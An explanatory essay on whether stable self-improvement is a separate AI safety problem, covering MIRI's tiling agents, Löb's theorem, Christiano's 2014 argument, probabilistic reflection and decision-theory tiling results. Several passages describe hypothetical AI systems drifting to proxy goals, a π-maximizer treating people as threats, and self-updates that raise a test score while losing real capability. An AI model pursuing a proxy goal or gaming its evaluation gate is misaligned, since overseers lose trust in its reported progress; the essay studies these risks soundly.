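# Is stable self-improvement a distinct AI safety problem, or will it be solved on the way to human-level AI?

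## What stable self-improvement is and how the dispute began

Stable self-improvement is the process by which an AI makes itself more capable while very probably keeping its original goal. The idea comes from theoretical work on AI safety, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers made it one of their central problems in the early 2010s. Paul Christiano, who had worked on the problem with them, summarized their question in a 2014 post, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. They wanted to know how to build an agent that acts rationally towards some goal, accepts changes to its own design, and "with very high probability" still has that goal afterwards. Christiano doubted that the question deserved the attention it was getting.

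Suppose an AI system plans deliveries of medicine to rural clinics, with the goal that no clinic runs out. Its planning code can compare a few thousand schedules a night, and the operators ask it to write a replacement that can compare millions. Before switching over, the AI has to determine whether the new code will still serve that goal. If the replacement scores each schedule by the number of deliveries completed, the system will be better at planning but will be planning for a different goal. This mistake would hardly have shown under the old planner, because its small search seldom found a schedule that did well on deliveries and badly on stock. The new planner would find such schedules within minutes and send vans repeatedly to the nearest clinic with one box each.

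In this literature, self-modification means that an agent changes its own design or the way it makes decisions. A successor is the agent that results, or a new agent that an earlier one designs. Self-modification can count as a case of building a successor because the agent faces the same choice either way. Once an AI overwrites its planner, the old planner can no longer correct anything, and the program the AI wrote takes over. The AI therefore has to predict what that program will do and whether that is good by the AI's present goal. It would have to make the same prediction if it built a second machine, handed over its work and switched itself off. Christiano accordingly wrote of an agent A that considers a future containing an agent B, where B might be a new design or A itself after some further observations. This treatment hides the fact that an agent can keep running and watch its successor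 only if the successor is separate.

An AI is aligned if it has the goals its developers intend it to have. MIRI's *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum* (2015) contrasted the goals that developers "actually intended" with some proxy on which a machine gets stuck. An AI can be stable without being aligned. If the delivery system had counted completed deliveries from the start, and every later version had done the same, it would have been perfectly stable but never aligned. An agent is calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, about one in a hundred of the changes it rates 99% likely to be safe should go wrong. Anyone who lets an AI judge its own successors is relying on its calibration as well as its goals.

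### Learning, training and recursive self-improvement

Every agent that takes in information changes itself in some sense. A commenter raised this point under Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), an early technical draft from MIRI, and the discussion turned to why nobody thinks of a pocket calculator as self-modifying. One answer was that a calculator stores the digits someone types but keeps performing the same operations on them. On that view, a system modifies itself only when its rules change as well as its memory. This distinction is hard to draw formally, since a machine with fixed rules can run a program whose rules change. It is even harder to draw in a neural network, because the same numerical weights hold both what the system knows and how it decides.

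Human beings are a poor guide to how a self-modifying AI would change, though people often cite them. In MIRI's August 2013 interview *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, said that he had gone from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, a large shift in how one weighs evidence, while his brain presumably kept the same core learning algorithm. Fallenstein, who studied mathematical models of behaviour at Bristol University, added that even people who reverse their politics do not come to feel a moral duty to make all everyday tools triangular. An AI that can rewrite its whole architecture has no such guarantee of staying near where it began.

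A company that trains its next model is also doing something different, because people choose the training method and test the result, and the old model doesn't have to approve anything. Developers still improve AI this way at the end of 2026, but AI does a growing share of the work. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation by mid-August. In November, a study of Anthropic by the evaluator METR, reported in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

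Recursive self-improvement is the term most easily confused with stable self-improvement. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines it as improving one's own ability to make improvements, so that each round makes the next one larger. Anthropic uses the phrase for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Both definitions concern capability, and neither requires the system to keep its goal. A system could improve itself recursively and drift a little further from its original goal in each round. It could also improve itself stably without recursion, by making a single careful change that preserves its goal.

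### Why the end of the chain mattered to MIRI

MIRI's interest in goals that survive many changes goes back to a 1965 argument by I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime code-breaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

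"Unquestionably" is too strong. Each round of design might be harder than the one before, and the economist Robin Hanson, whose view LessWrong contrasts with Yudkowsky's, expects improvements to accumulate slowly, with no sharp jump. But the concern about goals does not depend much on speed, because it arises in a long chain of machines designing machines whether the chain takes a week or a century.

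Fallenstein told MIRI that its research rested on Good's concept, and her reasoning shows how the concern moved from the first machine to the last. She reasoned that people design the first AI and can at least try to give it good goals, but the machine with the power to reshape the world comes many improvements later and is not designed by people. That machine could do harm without being hostile. Fallenstein's example was a computer whose only goal is to calculate π to as many digits as possible. It would treat people as atoms it could use for more computers, and as a possible threat because they would object. A good goal in the first AI therefore has to last through what Fallenstein called "billions of rewrites". Christiano later cut that number to tens.

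### From the workshops to Christiano's post

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, and Marcello Herreshoff did the research behind the 2013 draft. They refined it with Mihály Bárász and Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and again at a workshop in April 2013. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff released the draft, about 20,000 words aimed at mathematicians, that June. It introduced "tiling" agents, whose decision systems approve the construction of highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats from one successor to the next. The most direct way to describe such an agent in formal logic runs into Löb's theorem, which prevents the agent from trusting its own proofs in general. The draft offered partial ways around this. It left open how an agent that reasons with probabilities, as every realistic agent does, should decide on changes to itself.

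The draft's announcement acknowledged that this was far from working AI, but defended it with a comparison to chess. It argued that anyone who cannot give a recipe for perfect play with unlimited computing power is confused about the game, even though such a recipe is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997. One critic in the discussion objected that there might be something like ten billion equally plausible models of future AI, so work on any one of them would almost surely prove irrelevant, and it would be wiser to wait until it became clearer what real systems would look like. The reply was that research on a hard question has to start somewhere, and that people can at least say exactly what a crude formal model fails to do. The same side also conceded that those able to build AI would perhaps resolve the difficulty "as a side effect of doing something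 else". Christiano argued much the same seventeen months later.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, objected to the choice of tools. He would have started with martingales, a tool from probability theory that can bound the chance of failure over very long periods even when every step involves some randomness, and turned to mathematical logic only later, if at all. Fallenstein accepted that martingales were a more flexible way to budget risk across many rewrites, but thought that most rewrites would still require extreme confidence, which only formally checked proof was known to provide. She told MIRI that working so far ahead of current knowledge might lead to a dead end, but that waiting until people understood how advanced AI would work might leave too little time to finish.

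Christiano had taken part in research on the problem before he wrote about it. In October 2013, Muehlhauser said that Christiano was still developing the "probabilistic metamathematics" that had come out of the November 2012 workshop (Open Philanthropy, *Conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). Christiano posted *Stable self-improvement as a research problem* on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum on 17 November 2014, according to LessWrong. MIRI had kept the forum private for several months, and the post was already there when it opened to the public on 18 March 2015. The post also appears on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* under the title *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*.

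The post concludes that the problem "will probably be resolved en route to human-level AI" and that "it can probably be 'safely' delegated" to such an AI (the quotation marks around "safely" are Christiano's). Human-level AI here means AI that reasons and estimates about as well as capable people do, including about the design of AI. Both conclusions rest on the claim that a human-level reasoner would handle its successors correctly as a special case of decisions under logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one knows but that one has not had the time or power to work out. If the problem is resolved on the way, whoever builds human-level AI will have dealt with it in the course of other work, whereas delegation would let them leave it unsolved until then but require them to trust the AI with it.

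Four days later, Fallenstein (2014) replied in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?* that the post contained an argument she had not considered and that it had changed her mind significantly. She now found it plausible that an aligned AI with good reasoning, if its design was clean enough for people to understand, could make ten or twenty substantial improvements and then be much better placed than any human team to work out the rest. But she doubted that developers could get such an AI in time and be justifiably confident in it. By her account, Yudkowsky worried mostly about whether it would have the right goals, while she worried about whether it would reason well about problems on which nobody had tested it.

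MIRI continued the research, and in January 2015 Fallenstein and Nate Soares published a technical report on what they called Vingean reflection, or reasoning about an agent whose exact actions one cannot predict, typically because it is smarter. MIRI's *New report* explains that an agent able to predict its smarter successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor in abstract terms. The report presents formal proof as the best available model of such reasoning, even though real agents were unlikely to run on proofs alone. MIRI's wider agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists Vingean reflection and logical uncertainty as separate topics, although Christiano had just argued that the problem of successors was a special case of logical uncertainty.

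### Three questions in one dispute

That difference in classification raises one of three questions that the exchange mixes together, which is whether stable self-improvement is distinct from alignment in general. Suppose developers already had an AI that shared their goals and made estimates as well as they do. If it would choose its successors well without further help, stable self-improvement is not a separate problem, and all the work lies in building such an AI. If it could still go wrong because of a weakness specific to reasoning about itself or about more capable systems, developers would have another problem to solve after alignment.

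Whether the problem is unusually hard is a separate question from whether it is distinct, because even a special case of a broader problem can be the hardest case. Christiano thought the main disagreement was over whether this was "an extra-especially hard problem". The answer depends on practical matters, such as how many successive changes are made and whether anyone would notice a bad one.

The remaining question is whether work done in advance is worth more than work done when the need arises. Christiano's intuition was that advance work is not worth much, because an AI good enough to need the answer would also be good enough to help find it. The main reason to think otherwise is competition. A careful developer has to wait until it is confident in a change, while less careful rivals do not, so research finished early could save time when delays matter most.

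Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than one might expect. Fallenstein agreed with much of what Christiano claimed a trustworthy human-level AI could do for itself. But she still planned to keep looking for ways to use something like formal proof where very high confidence was needed, because she was not sure anyone would have such an AI in time.

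## Why an agent that relies on proof cannot approve its own successor

MIRI was drawn to proof because a proof is as reliable as its axioms. If the axioms are true, an AI can make thousands of proved changes to itself without adding a new chance of failure each time. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives this as the reason for studying something like proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore described a very simple agent that acts only on proofs, but such an agent could not approve even an exact copy of itself.

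### A planner that acts only on proofs

Suppose the delivery system's present planner, M₁, follows a single rule: it takes an action only after finding a proof that the action will achieve G, the sentence "no clinic runs out of medicine this year". M₁ reasons in a formal system S, so the proof must be in S. S is a fixed list of axioms and rules of inference, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and a computer can check its proofs line by line.

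Logicians write S ⊢ A when S proves the sentence A. A proof is a finite string of symbols, and one can code strings as numbers, so sentences of arithmetic can describe proofs. The arithmetic sentence □A means that a proof of A exists in S. If A is "the Tuesday schedule keeps every clinic in stock", then □A is about strings of symbols rather than clinics.

Now M₁ considers switching on a successor, M₂, and shutting itself down. M₂ uses the same system S and follows the same rule, and M₁ has its full source code. Before M₁ can act, it needs a proof that switching on M₂ will achieve G. The mathematician Nik Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, set out the reasoning this would take. In simplified form it has five lines:

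1. If M₁ switches on M₂, then M₂ takes some action b.
2. M₂ takes an action only after finding a proof in S that the action achieves G.
3. So a proof exists in S that b achieves G. In symbols, □(M₂ takes b → G).
4. So b does achieve G. In symbols, M₂ takes b → G.
5. So switching on M₂ achieves G.

M₁ can derive lines 2 and 3 from the source code. Weaver assumes that it can also derive line 1, for instance because M₂ has a slow method to fall back on if it finds nothing better. The problem is line 4, which infers "it is true" from "M₂ proved it". Anyone who believes that S proves only true things makes this inference without noticing, but M₁ has to prove it in S. To do that, M₁ needs □A → A for every sentence A on which M₂ might act. Logicians call this principle the soundness of S.

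The same gap appears when a machine builds an assistant rather than a successor. In one of Weaver's examples, the assistant searches for proofs in S and reports that it has proved the sentence the machine needs. The machine knows that the assistant reasons correctly in S, so it knows that a proof exists. But it cannot act until it has fetched the proof and checked every line, even though it already knows that the check will succeed.

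### Löb's theorem

M₁ cannot fill the gap by looking harder for a proof of soundness. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, rules it out:

If S ⊢ (□A → A), then S ⊢ A.

S can prove "if A has a proof, then A is true" only when S can already prove A. So M₁ can prove line 4 for a particular action only if it can prove without M₂'s help that the action achieves G. It cannot do this for any of the actions that made M₂ worth building, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

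The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, which states "if L has a proof, then A". Suppose that S proves □A → A. Then S can make the following argument. If L has a proof, then S can prove that L has a proof, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. S can also prove L, which states that A follows if L has a proof. S can therefore prove A, and by the supposition A is true. So if L has a proof, then A. This is L, so S has proved L. S can therefore prove that L has a proof, and A follows.

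Adding soundness as an extra axiom makes things worse. When A is 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 means that S is consistent, and by Löb's theorem a system that proves this about itself also proves 0 = 1. Everything follows from a contradiction, so M₁ would find a proof that any action achieves G, including leaving the vans in the garage.

The argument requires only that S can build sentences like L and that □ has three properties: if S proves A, it also proves □A; S proves that □(A → B) and □A together imply □B; and S proves that □A implies □□A. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that the standard logics of knowledge and belief have these properties too, and that they become inconsistent once they admit self-referential sentences. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy build on one of those logics. Limiting an agent's computing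 power does not automatically avoid the problem, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of the theorem for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.

### Why M₁ cannot check the actions one at a time

Despite Löb's theorem, M₁ can check a particular proof. If M₁ could predict that M₂ would send two vans north on Tuesday, and work through the proof that doing so was right, it would not need line 4 as a general principle. But M₁ would then be doing M₂'s planning, so there would be no point in switching M₂ on.

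M₁ therefore has to reason about M₂ in general terms, concluding that M₂ will have a good reason for whatever it does. MIRI's 2015 report calls this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincing characters much cleverer than himself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) follows the 2013 draft in making this a requirement: any theory of stable agents must allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do.

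A long chain makes the requirement stricter. Developers who switch on M₁ are indirectly approving the planner that will exist a thousand changes later, which may use design principles nobody has discovered yet. Since they cannot inspect that planner, they can only argue that M₁ accepts only good successors, that those accept only good successors, and so on. M₁ needs to be able to use the same argument, which depends on line 4.

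### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

The simplest repair is to loosen M₁'s rule so that a proof of □A counts as well as a proof of A. This solves the problem with the assistant, since M₁ may now act when it knows only that a proof exists. But as Weaver notes, the repair fails if M₁ proves only "A or □A", because M₁ needs a proof of one half to act and has proved neither separately. M₁ also cannot delete every □ from a sentence before applying its rule, because this can turn a true sentence into a false one.

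Weaver's own repair adds a predicate to S, meaning roughly that one has a perfect rational justification for asserting a sentence. The enlarged system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, and an agent may act on whatever is assertible. This lets the agent act on an assistant's reports about particular actions. A successor that acts by itself is harder to approve, because M₁ has to approve in advance every judgment M₂ will ever make. One of Weaver's suggestions is to let M₂ think but not act, which for a self-modifying system means that it can't change some of its own code.

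#### Weaker successors

M₁ can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, and let each Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ plus an axiom that Sₙ is sound. A planner that reasons in S₁₀ can carry out line 4 for a successor that reasons in S₉, which can do the same for one that reasons in S₈. After ten replacements, the planner reasons in S₀ and cannot approve another successor this way. Each planner can also prove less than the one that built it.

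The 2013 draft contains two constructions in which the chain never ends and no agent falls below a chosen level of deductive power. One of them, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, replaces the definite level with a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified whole number. An agent may trust its own proofs at level κ and its successor's at level κ − 1. Every agent's rule is written with the same κ, so a successor can be an exact copy of its predecessor, although each replacement uses up some trust.

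Weaver called the draft's constructions "clever" but thought they had a nonstandard flavour, and expected that any solution would. His own version shows why, because it gives the agents an endless sequence of numbers κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on, each greater than the next. The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 satisfy the first three conditions, but no ordinary whole numbers satisfy all of them, because a whole number cannot keep decreasing forever without going below zero. The axioms are still consistent, since any proof uses only finitely many of them. M₁ can approve M₂, and M₂ can approve M₃, because each successor's criterion looks slightly stricter than its predecessor's. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as some very large number that nobody has specified. That may be good enough for a formal model, but it is uncomfortable to rely on in a machine.

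Letting every agent approve its successor also creates a new way to fail. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* notes that the strongest repairs lead to inconsistency, while weaker ones can lead to indefinite procrastination. If M₁ can always prove that its successor will deliver the medicine, it may leave the job to M₂, which may leave it to M₃ for the same reason. If this continues forever, the medicine is never delivered, even though a proof supports every handover.

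#### Proving that proofs will exist

A more recent LessWrong post, *Working through a small tiling result*, changes what the agent has to prove. Its example is a program that is asked whether it would like some chocolate and whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate. An obvious design accepts Y only after proving that every program in every chain starting from Y will accept the chocolate. When Y is a copy of the program itself, the proof again requires □A → A, and Löb's theorem blocks it.

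The post's remedy is to redefine a good program as one that accepts the chocolate and accepts a successor only if a proof exists that the successor is good. The program then accepts a successor exactly when it finds such a proof. To approve a copy of itself, it has to show that whenever it finds a proof that a successor Y is good, such a proof exists, which is trivially true.

The program no longer uses line 4 in its reasoning, but the designer still needs it. The designer knows that every successor comes with a proof, but has to assume that S is sound to conclude that every successor accepts the chocolate. A person outside the system is free to assume this. The repair is narrow, however. The program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, even though that successor would be safe. The post calls the method brittle and specific to the problem, and credits the idea to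 a suggestion made thirteen years earlier.

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* argues that the agent can believe S is sound, as long as it holds this belief outside S. Any agent that acts on what it proves in S already behaves as if S were sound, so it might as well trust others' proofs in S too. This is a fair description of how a mathematician thinks, but it is less clear how it helps to build M₁, whose decisions would then come from S together with the outside belief. If we write this combination as a larger formal system, Löb's theorem applies to that system, and M₁ again cannot approve a successor that uses the whole combination.

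#### A checker that never changes

Developers can also keep one part of the system fixed and use it to check every change. Nada Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026) describes software that can rewrite its own interpreter, the program that determines what its instructions do. Changes can come from any source, including a language model, but each must come with a proof. A change takes effect only if a small program called a kernel verifies its proof.

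In Amin's example, each change has to be a conservative extension, meaning that everything that worked before must still give the same result. One proposal gives a meaning to expressions that begin with a number, so that (2 3 4) evaluates to 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The kernel accepts it because ordinary sums such as 1 + 2 are unaffected. Another proposal would double every numerical result. It never takes effect because no proof exists that it preserves the old results. Every part except the kernel can change, including the criterion for accepting changes, which can change only if a similar check one level up approves it.

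This design avoids the Löbian obstacle by having the kernel, rather than M₂, evaluate M₃, so M₁ does not have to prove that M₂ will evaluate M₃ correctly. Nothing inside the system has to prove the kernel sound either. The developers trust it from outside, as they would trust any program small enough to examine thoroughly. The drawbacks are that the kernel can never improve and that someone has to define the property that matters in a form the kernel can check. This is much easier for "old programs give the same results" than for "the planner still has the goal of keeping clinics in stock".

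A fixed checker also turns down some good changes. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) consider an automatic gate that receives a program p and a proposed replacement q, and must always either accept or reject q. They prove that no such gate can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a q that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. A gate that demands proofs can avoid accepting anything bad, but it will miss infinitely many real improvements.

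The infinitely many undecidable cases may be less of a problem than they sound, because the theorem covers all possible programs, and an AI that writes its own successor can choose a design that is easy to prove things about. Steinhardt made this point in his exchanges with Fallenstein, who agreed that undecidable cases were not the issue. She was concerned that even when the successor, M₂, is safe for an obvious reason, M₁ cannot prove it safe if that reason involves M₂'s own proofs.

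A test with a time limit can be both reliable and complete, but only with respect to the score it measures. In an example from Moser and colleagues, applied here to twenty tasks, the original program solves every task but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes the program fast on one more task and wrong on another. After ten updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 10, while the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 20 to 10. Each update raised the measured score, so the gate was correct by its own standard to approve it. Running the test again with a longer limit would expose the loss, and Moser and colleagues recommend doing this from time to time.

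### What changes when agents use probabilities

Practical AI systems estimate far more than they prove, so the obstacle's practical importance depends largely on whether it also arises without formal proof. In 2013, Fallenstein expected agents that use probabilities to face similar limits on self-reference. Stuart Armstrong, another researcher who worked with MIRI, observed the same year that Löb's theorem itself does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

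Armstrong's reason is that one step in the theorem's proof has no exact counterpart for probabilities. The step is that if S proves a sentence, S can prove that it does so. The corresponding claim for probabilities would be that if an agent gives A a probability of at least 90%, it is certain that it does. A consistent agent cannot always know its own probabilities this exactly. Sometimes it can be certain only that the probability is above 89.999%. The gap can be as small as one likes but not zero, and the proof fails without the exact version.

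A contradiction such as 0 = 1 shows the difference between proof-based and probabilistic agents. A proof-based agent cannot prove "if I have a proof that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because that would establish its own consistency. A probabilistic agent can know that it gives 0 = 1 a probability below 1%. It can then be sure, without contradiction, that "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90%, then 0 = 1" is true, because the condition is never met.

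Fallenstein had some reason for this expectation, because self-reference does limit probabilistic agents in another way. Consider the sentence "this agent gives this sentence a probability below one half", and suppose the agent knows exactly what probability it gives the sentence. If that probability is below one half, the agent can see that the sentence is true and should give it a probability of 1. If it is one half or more, the agent can see that the sentence is false and should give it 0. The agent contradicts itself either way, so the small gap in its self-knowledge is unavoidable. But a gap of a thousandth of a percentage point restricts an agent far less than being unable to approve a copy of itself.

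*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász, 2013) showed that a consistent assignment of probabilities with nearly exact self-knowledge exists, but warned that this did not resolve the Löbian obstacle. That would still require finding a version that a computer could calculate, and then showing a self-modifying agent using it.

Replacing proof with probabilities also makes the agent easier to mislead. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, so M₁ can safely accept one from any source, even a search program it does not understand. If M₁ relies on probabilities, a clever search program could choose true facts that make a bad schedule look good, and M₁'s estimate would change again if it saw the facts left out. The 2013 draft's division of labour, in which one component suggests actions and another verifies them, therefore does not transfer to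 agents that maximize expected utility, meaning the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

#### Logical induction

In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction, which assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has settled them. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from its beliefs. The usual justification for its rules, as Demski and colleagues explain, is that a bookmaker could guarantee a profit from anyone who breaks them. But a bookmaker with unlimited time to calculate could do that to any real reasoner. Logical induction therefore sets a weaker requirement, which is that no betting strategy simple enough to describe and quick enough to compute can exploit the reasoner without limit. One can picture a market where many such strategies trade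 in mathematical claims and the prices serve as probabilities.

Löb's theorem stops M₁ from concluding that a statement is true because M₂ proved it, but a logical inductor can take a similar step with probabilities. According to the author's reply under *Working through a small tiling result*, if a logical inductor learns that its later self will give an event a probability p, its own probability for the event tends towards p over time. For example, if it learns that it will later consider an event 90% likely, its own estimate tends towards 90%.

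The guarantee holds only in the long run. It allows any finite number of mistakes, and early beliefs can be almost anything because the inductor has not yet made them coherent. The method also needs far too much computation for practical use. It covers only beliefs, so an agent still needs a rule for choosing actions, including changes to itself. Demski and colleagues report that a 2023 attempt to combine logical induction with their preferred decision rule did not yield a tiling theorem.

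### Tiling theorems without Löb

*Understanding Trust* sets aside formal proof and examines when an agent that maximizes expected utility would want to change itself. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other given the chance. An agent's properties tile if its earlier self trusts its later self.

Many familiar decision rules do not tile. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay can expect to gain $45 on average (half of $100 minus half of $10). After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that decides afresh at that point refuses. If that agent knew about the game before the toss, it would want to rewrite itself to pay.

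Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes this reason for rewriting. The agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew how things would turn out, so it pays. The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses the best action for one observation at a time, while Dai's later UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, which specifies what to do after every possible observation.

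#### The theorem for UDT 1.1 and its proof

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, policy fairness, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its outward behaviour. Expected utility may depend on whether the agent walks east, for example, but not on what processor it runs on or what programming language it is written in. Any tiling theorem needs some assumption like this, because it would fail in a world where agents were penalized for staying the same.

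For any policy π, let eff(π) be the policy that behaves identically from the outside but never modifies itself. If π has a robot rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, then under eff(π) the robot only pretends to solder and afterwards does whatever the rewired robot would have done. The theorem states that, given policy fairness, UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. The proof is short:

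1. Take any self-modifying policy π.
2. eff(π) contains no self-modification, so applying eff again changes nothing: eff(eff(π)) = eff(π).
3. So π and eff(π) have the same outward behaviour.
4. By policy fairness, they have the same expected utility.

The agent can do just as well without modifying itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes the whole policy, leaving no later decision for the agent to trust. No powerful agent could work out its response to every situation in advance, and the theorem does not meet the Vingean requirement.

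#### The theorem for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 makes separate decisions, but it can fail to coordinate them. Suppose an agent has to choose between a green button and a red button twice, with no memory of the earlier press. It receives $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it believes that it presses red on the other occasion, red is worth $5 and green is worth nothing, so it presses red. It would get $10 if it could rewrite itself to press green both times.

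The theorem for UDT 1.0 rules out such cases with a second assumption, policy coordination, which means that if a policy as a whole is at least as good as the agent's own, then each of its actions, judged separately, also looks at least as good as what the agent actually does. Given policy fairness and policy coordination, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. For any such action, fairness guarantees that an equally good policy without self-modification exists, and coordination guarantees that this policy's action looks at least as good to the agent when it chooses.

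Demski and colleagues object that the agent in this result trusts itself only because of "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good". A theory of self-trust should explain how an agent could reach that belief, but this one assumes it from the start.

They prove another theorem for UDT 1.0, in which the agent knows that its later actions will follow its decision rule but not which actions they will be. This meets the Vingean requirement in form, but the agent has to either know exactly how valuable its later choice will be or overestimate it. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you know the move. The theorem also lets each self-modification change only one entry in the policy table.

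*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the requirement for exact knowledge. It shows that an error of size ε in the agent's estimate of its later choice adds at most ε to the apparent advantage of self-modification. It then proves that, for an agent that learns from repeated decisions, this advantage averaged over time tends to zero. The proof requires either further conditions on how the agent's decisions affect one another or that the agent commit to keep trying every combination of ordinary actions. The agent can still make mistakes, provided they become rare. This makes the result less reassuring for self-modification than for choices the agent can make again, because a single mistaken modification may replace the agent that was learning.

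All these theorems also leave out the delivery system's reason for changing. Their agents can already choose the option that is best according to their own beliefs, and thinking takes them no time or computation, so a faster planner would not help them. The theorems show that such an agent has no wish to change, but stable self-improvement requires an agent that wants to become more capable and keeps its goal as it does so. Demski and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic theorem would have to account for limited computation, and they offer only conjectures about how to get one.

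Demski has nevertheless said he has lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling. Probabilistic results seem strong enough to him, and their solutions look less suspicious. He also thinks agents are better described as acting on expected value than as proving every action safe. He still thinks reasoning like Löb's may matter for cooperation between agents, which Critch also studied.

### From provers to practical AI

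Löb's theorem implies that an agent allowed to act only on what it proves in the formal system S cannot prove in S that an equally strong successor's proofs are reliable, even with more computing power. This does not make the successor unsafe. Developers who are confident in S can easily approve the successor because their reasoning is not confined to S.

The theorem also gives little reason to expect this obstacle in practical AI systems, which MIRI's own researchers did not expect to run on proofs alone. In a comment on Open Philanthropy's website, one of them instead defended logic as a way to study how any system should reason when it cannot work out all the consequences of what it knows. Moser and colleagues describe the gates in use today as reward models, test suites and automated reviewers, none of which has to prove its own soundness before it approves a change. Their weakness is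 that a change can raise the score without improving the system.

The Löbian obstacle is therefore weak evidence that stable self-improvement is a distinct problem. It would be stronger evidence if someone had shown that probabilistic agents with limited computing power also fail to approve good successors. Nobody has shown this, or proved that such agents succeed under realistic conditions. Christiano thought that people's ordinary confidence in their own later judgment was some evidence that these agents would succeed.

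## The argument that a human-level reasoner would judge its successors correctly

People decide every day whether to rely on a new colleague or a new machine without proving that it will reason soundly. Christiano argued that an AI able to estimate as well as people do could decide about its successors in the same way. His *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* considers an agent A that is thinking about an outcome in which an agent B exists. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

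1. A has our goals. We can represent them by a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.
2. A estimates any particular quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as we do.
3. The expected value of U, given that B exists, is one of these quantities.
4. So A will not predictably overestimate or underestimate how good it would be for B to exist.

If B also maximizes U, A should realize that B's existence will tend to be good. If B has a different goal, A should be as likely to notice as we would be. A never has to prove anything about B, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle.

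The word "predictably" limits the conclusion to the claim that we could not have said beforehand in which direction A would err. A can still be badly wrong about a particular successor.

### Trading reliability against capability

One fear about self-improving AI is that it would design its successor carelessly. Christiano did not take this fear very seriously, because an AI with our goals and calibrated beliefs would make the right tradeoff between reliability and efficiency "by construction".

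Suppose a faster planner would prevent 40 stock-outs a year at the clinics, but might turn out to have the wrong goal and cause 2,000 before the operators switched it off. If the chance of this is 1%, switching would prevent 0.99 × 40 − 0.01 × 2,000, or about 20, stock-outs on average, so the system should switch. If the chance is 3%, switching would cause about 21 on average, so the system should keep the old planner. The break-even point is just under 2%. A system that knows the chances and cares about stock-outs as much as the operators do will find this point without a special rule about caution.

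But a calibrated system may still be unable to tell good planners from bad ones. Suppose it has 100 proposed planners, three of which have the wrong goal. If it gives each a 3% chance of being bad, it is perfectly calibrated and refuses them all. A more discerning system might narrow the bad ones down to ten suspects, give each suspect a 30% chance, and safely choose among the other ninety. Both systems decide correctly given what they know, but the first never improves. The corollary therefore resolves the worry about recklessness, but not the question of how much capability a cautious AI would give up.

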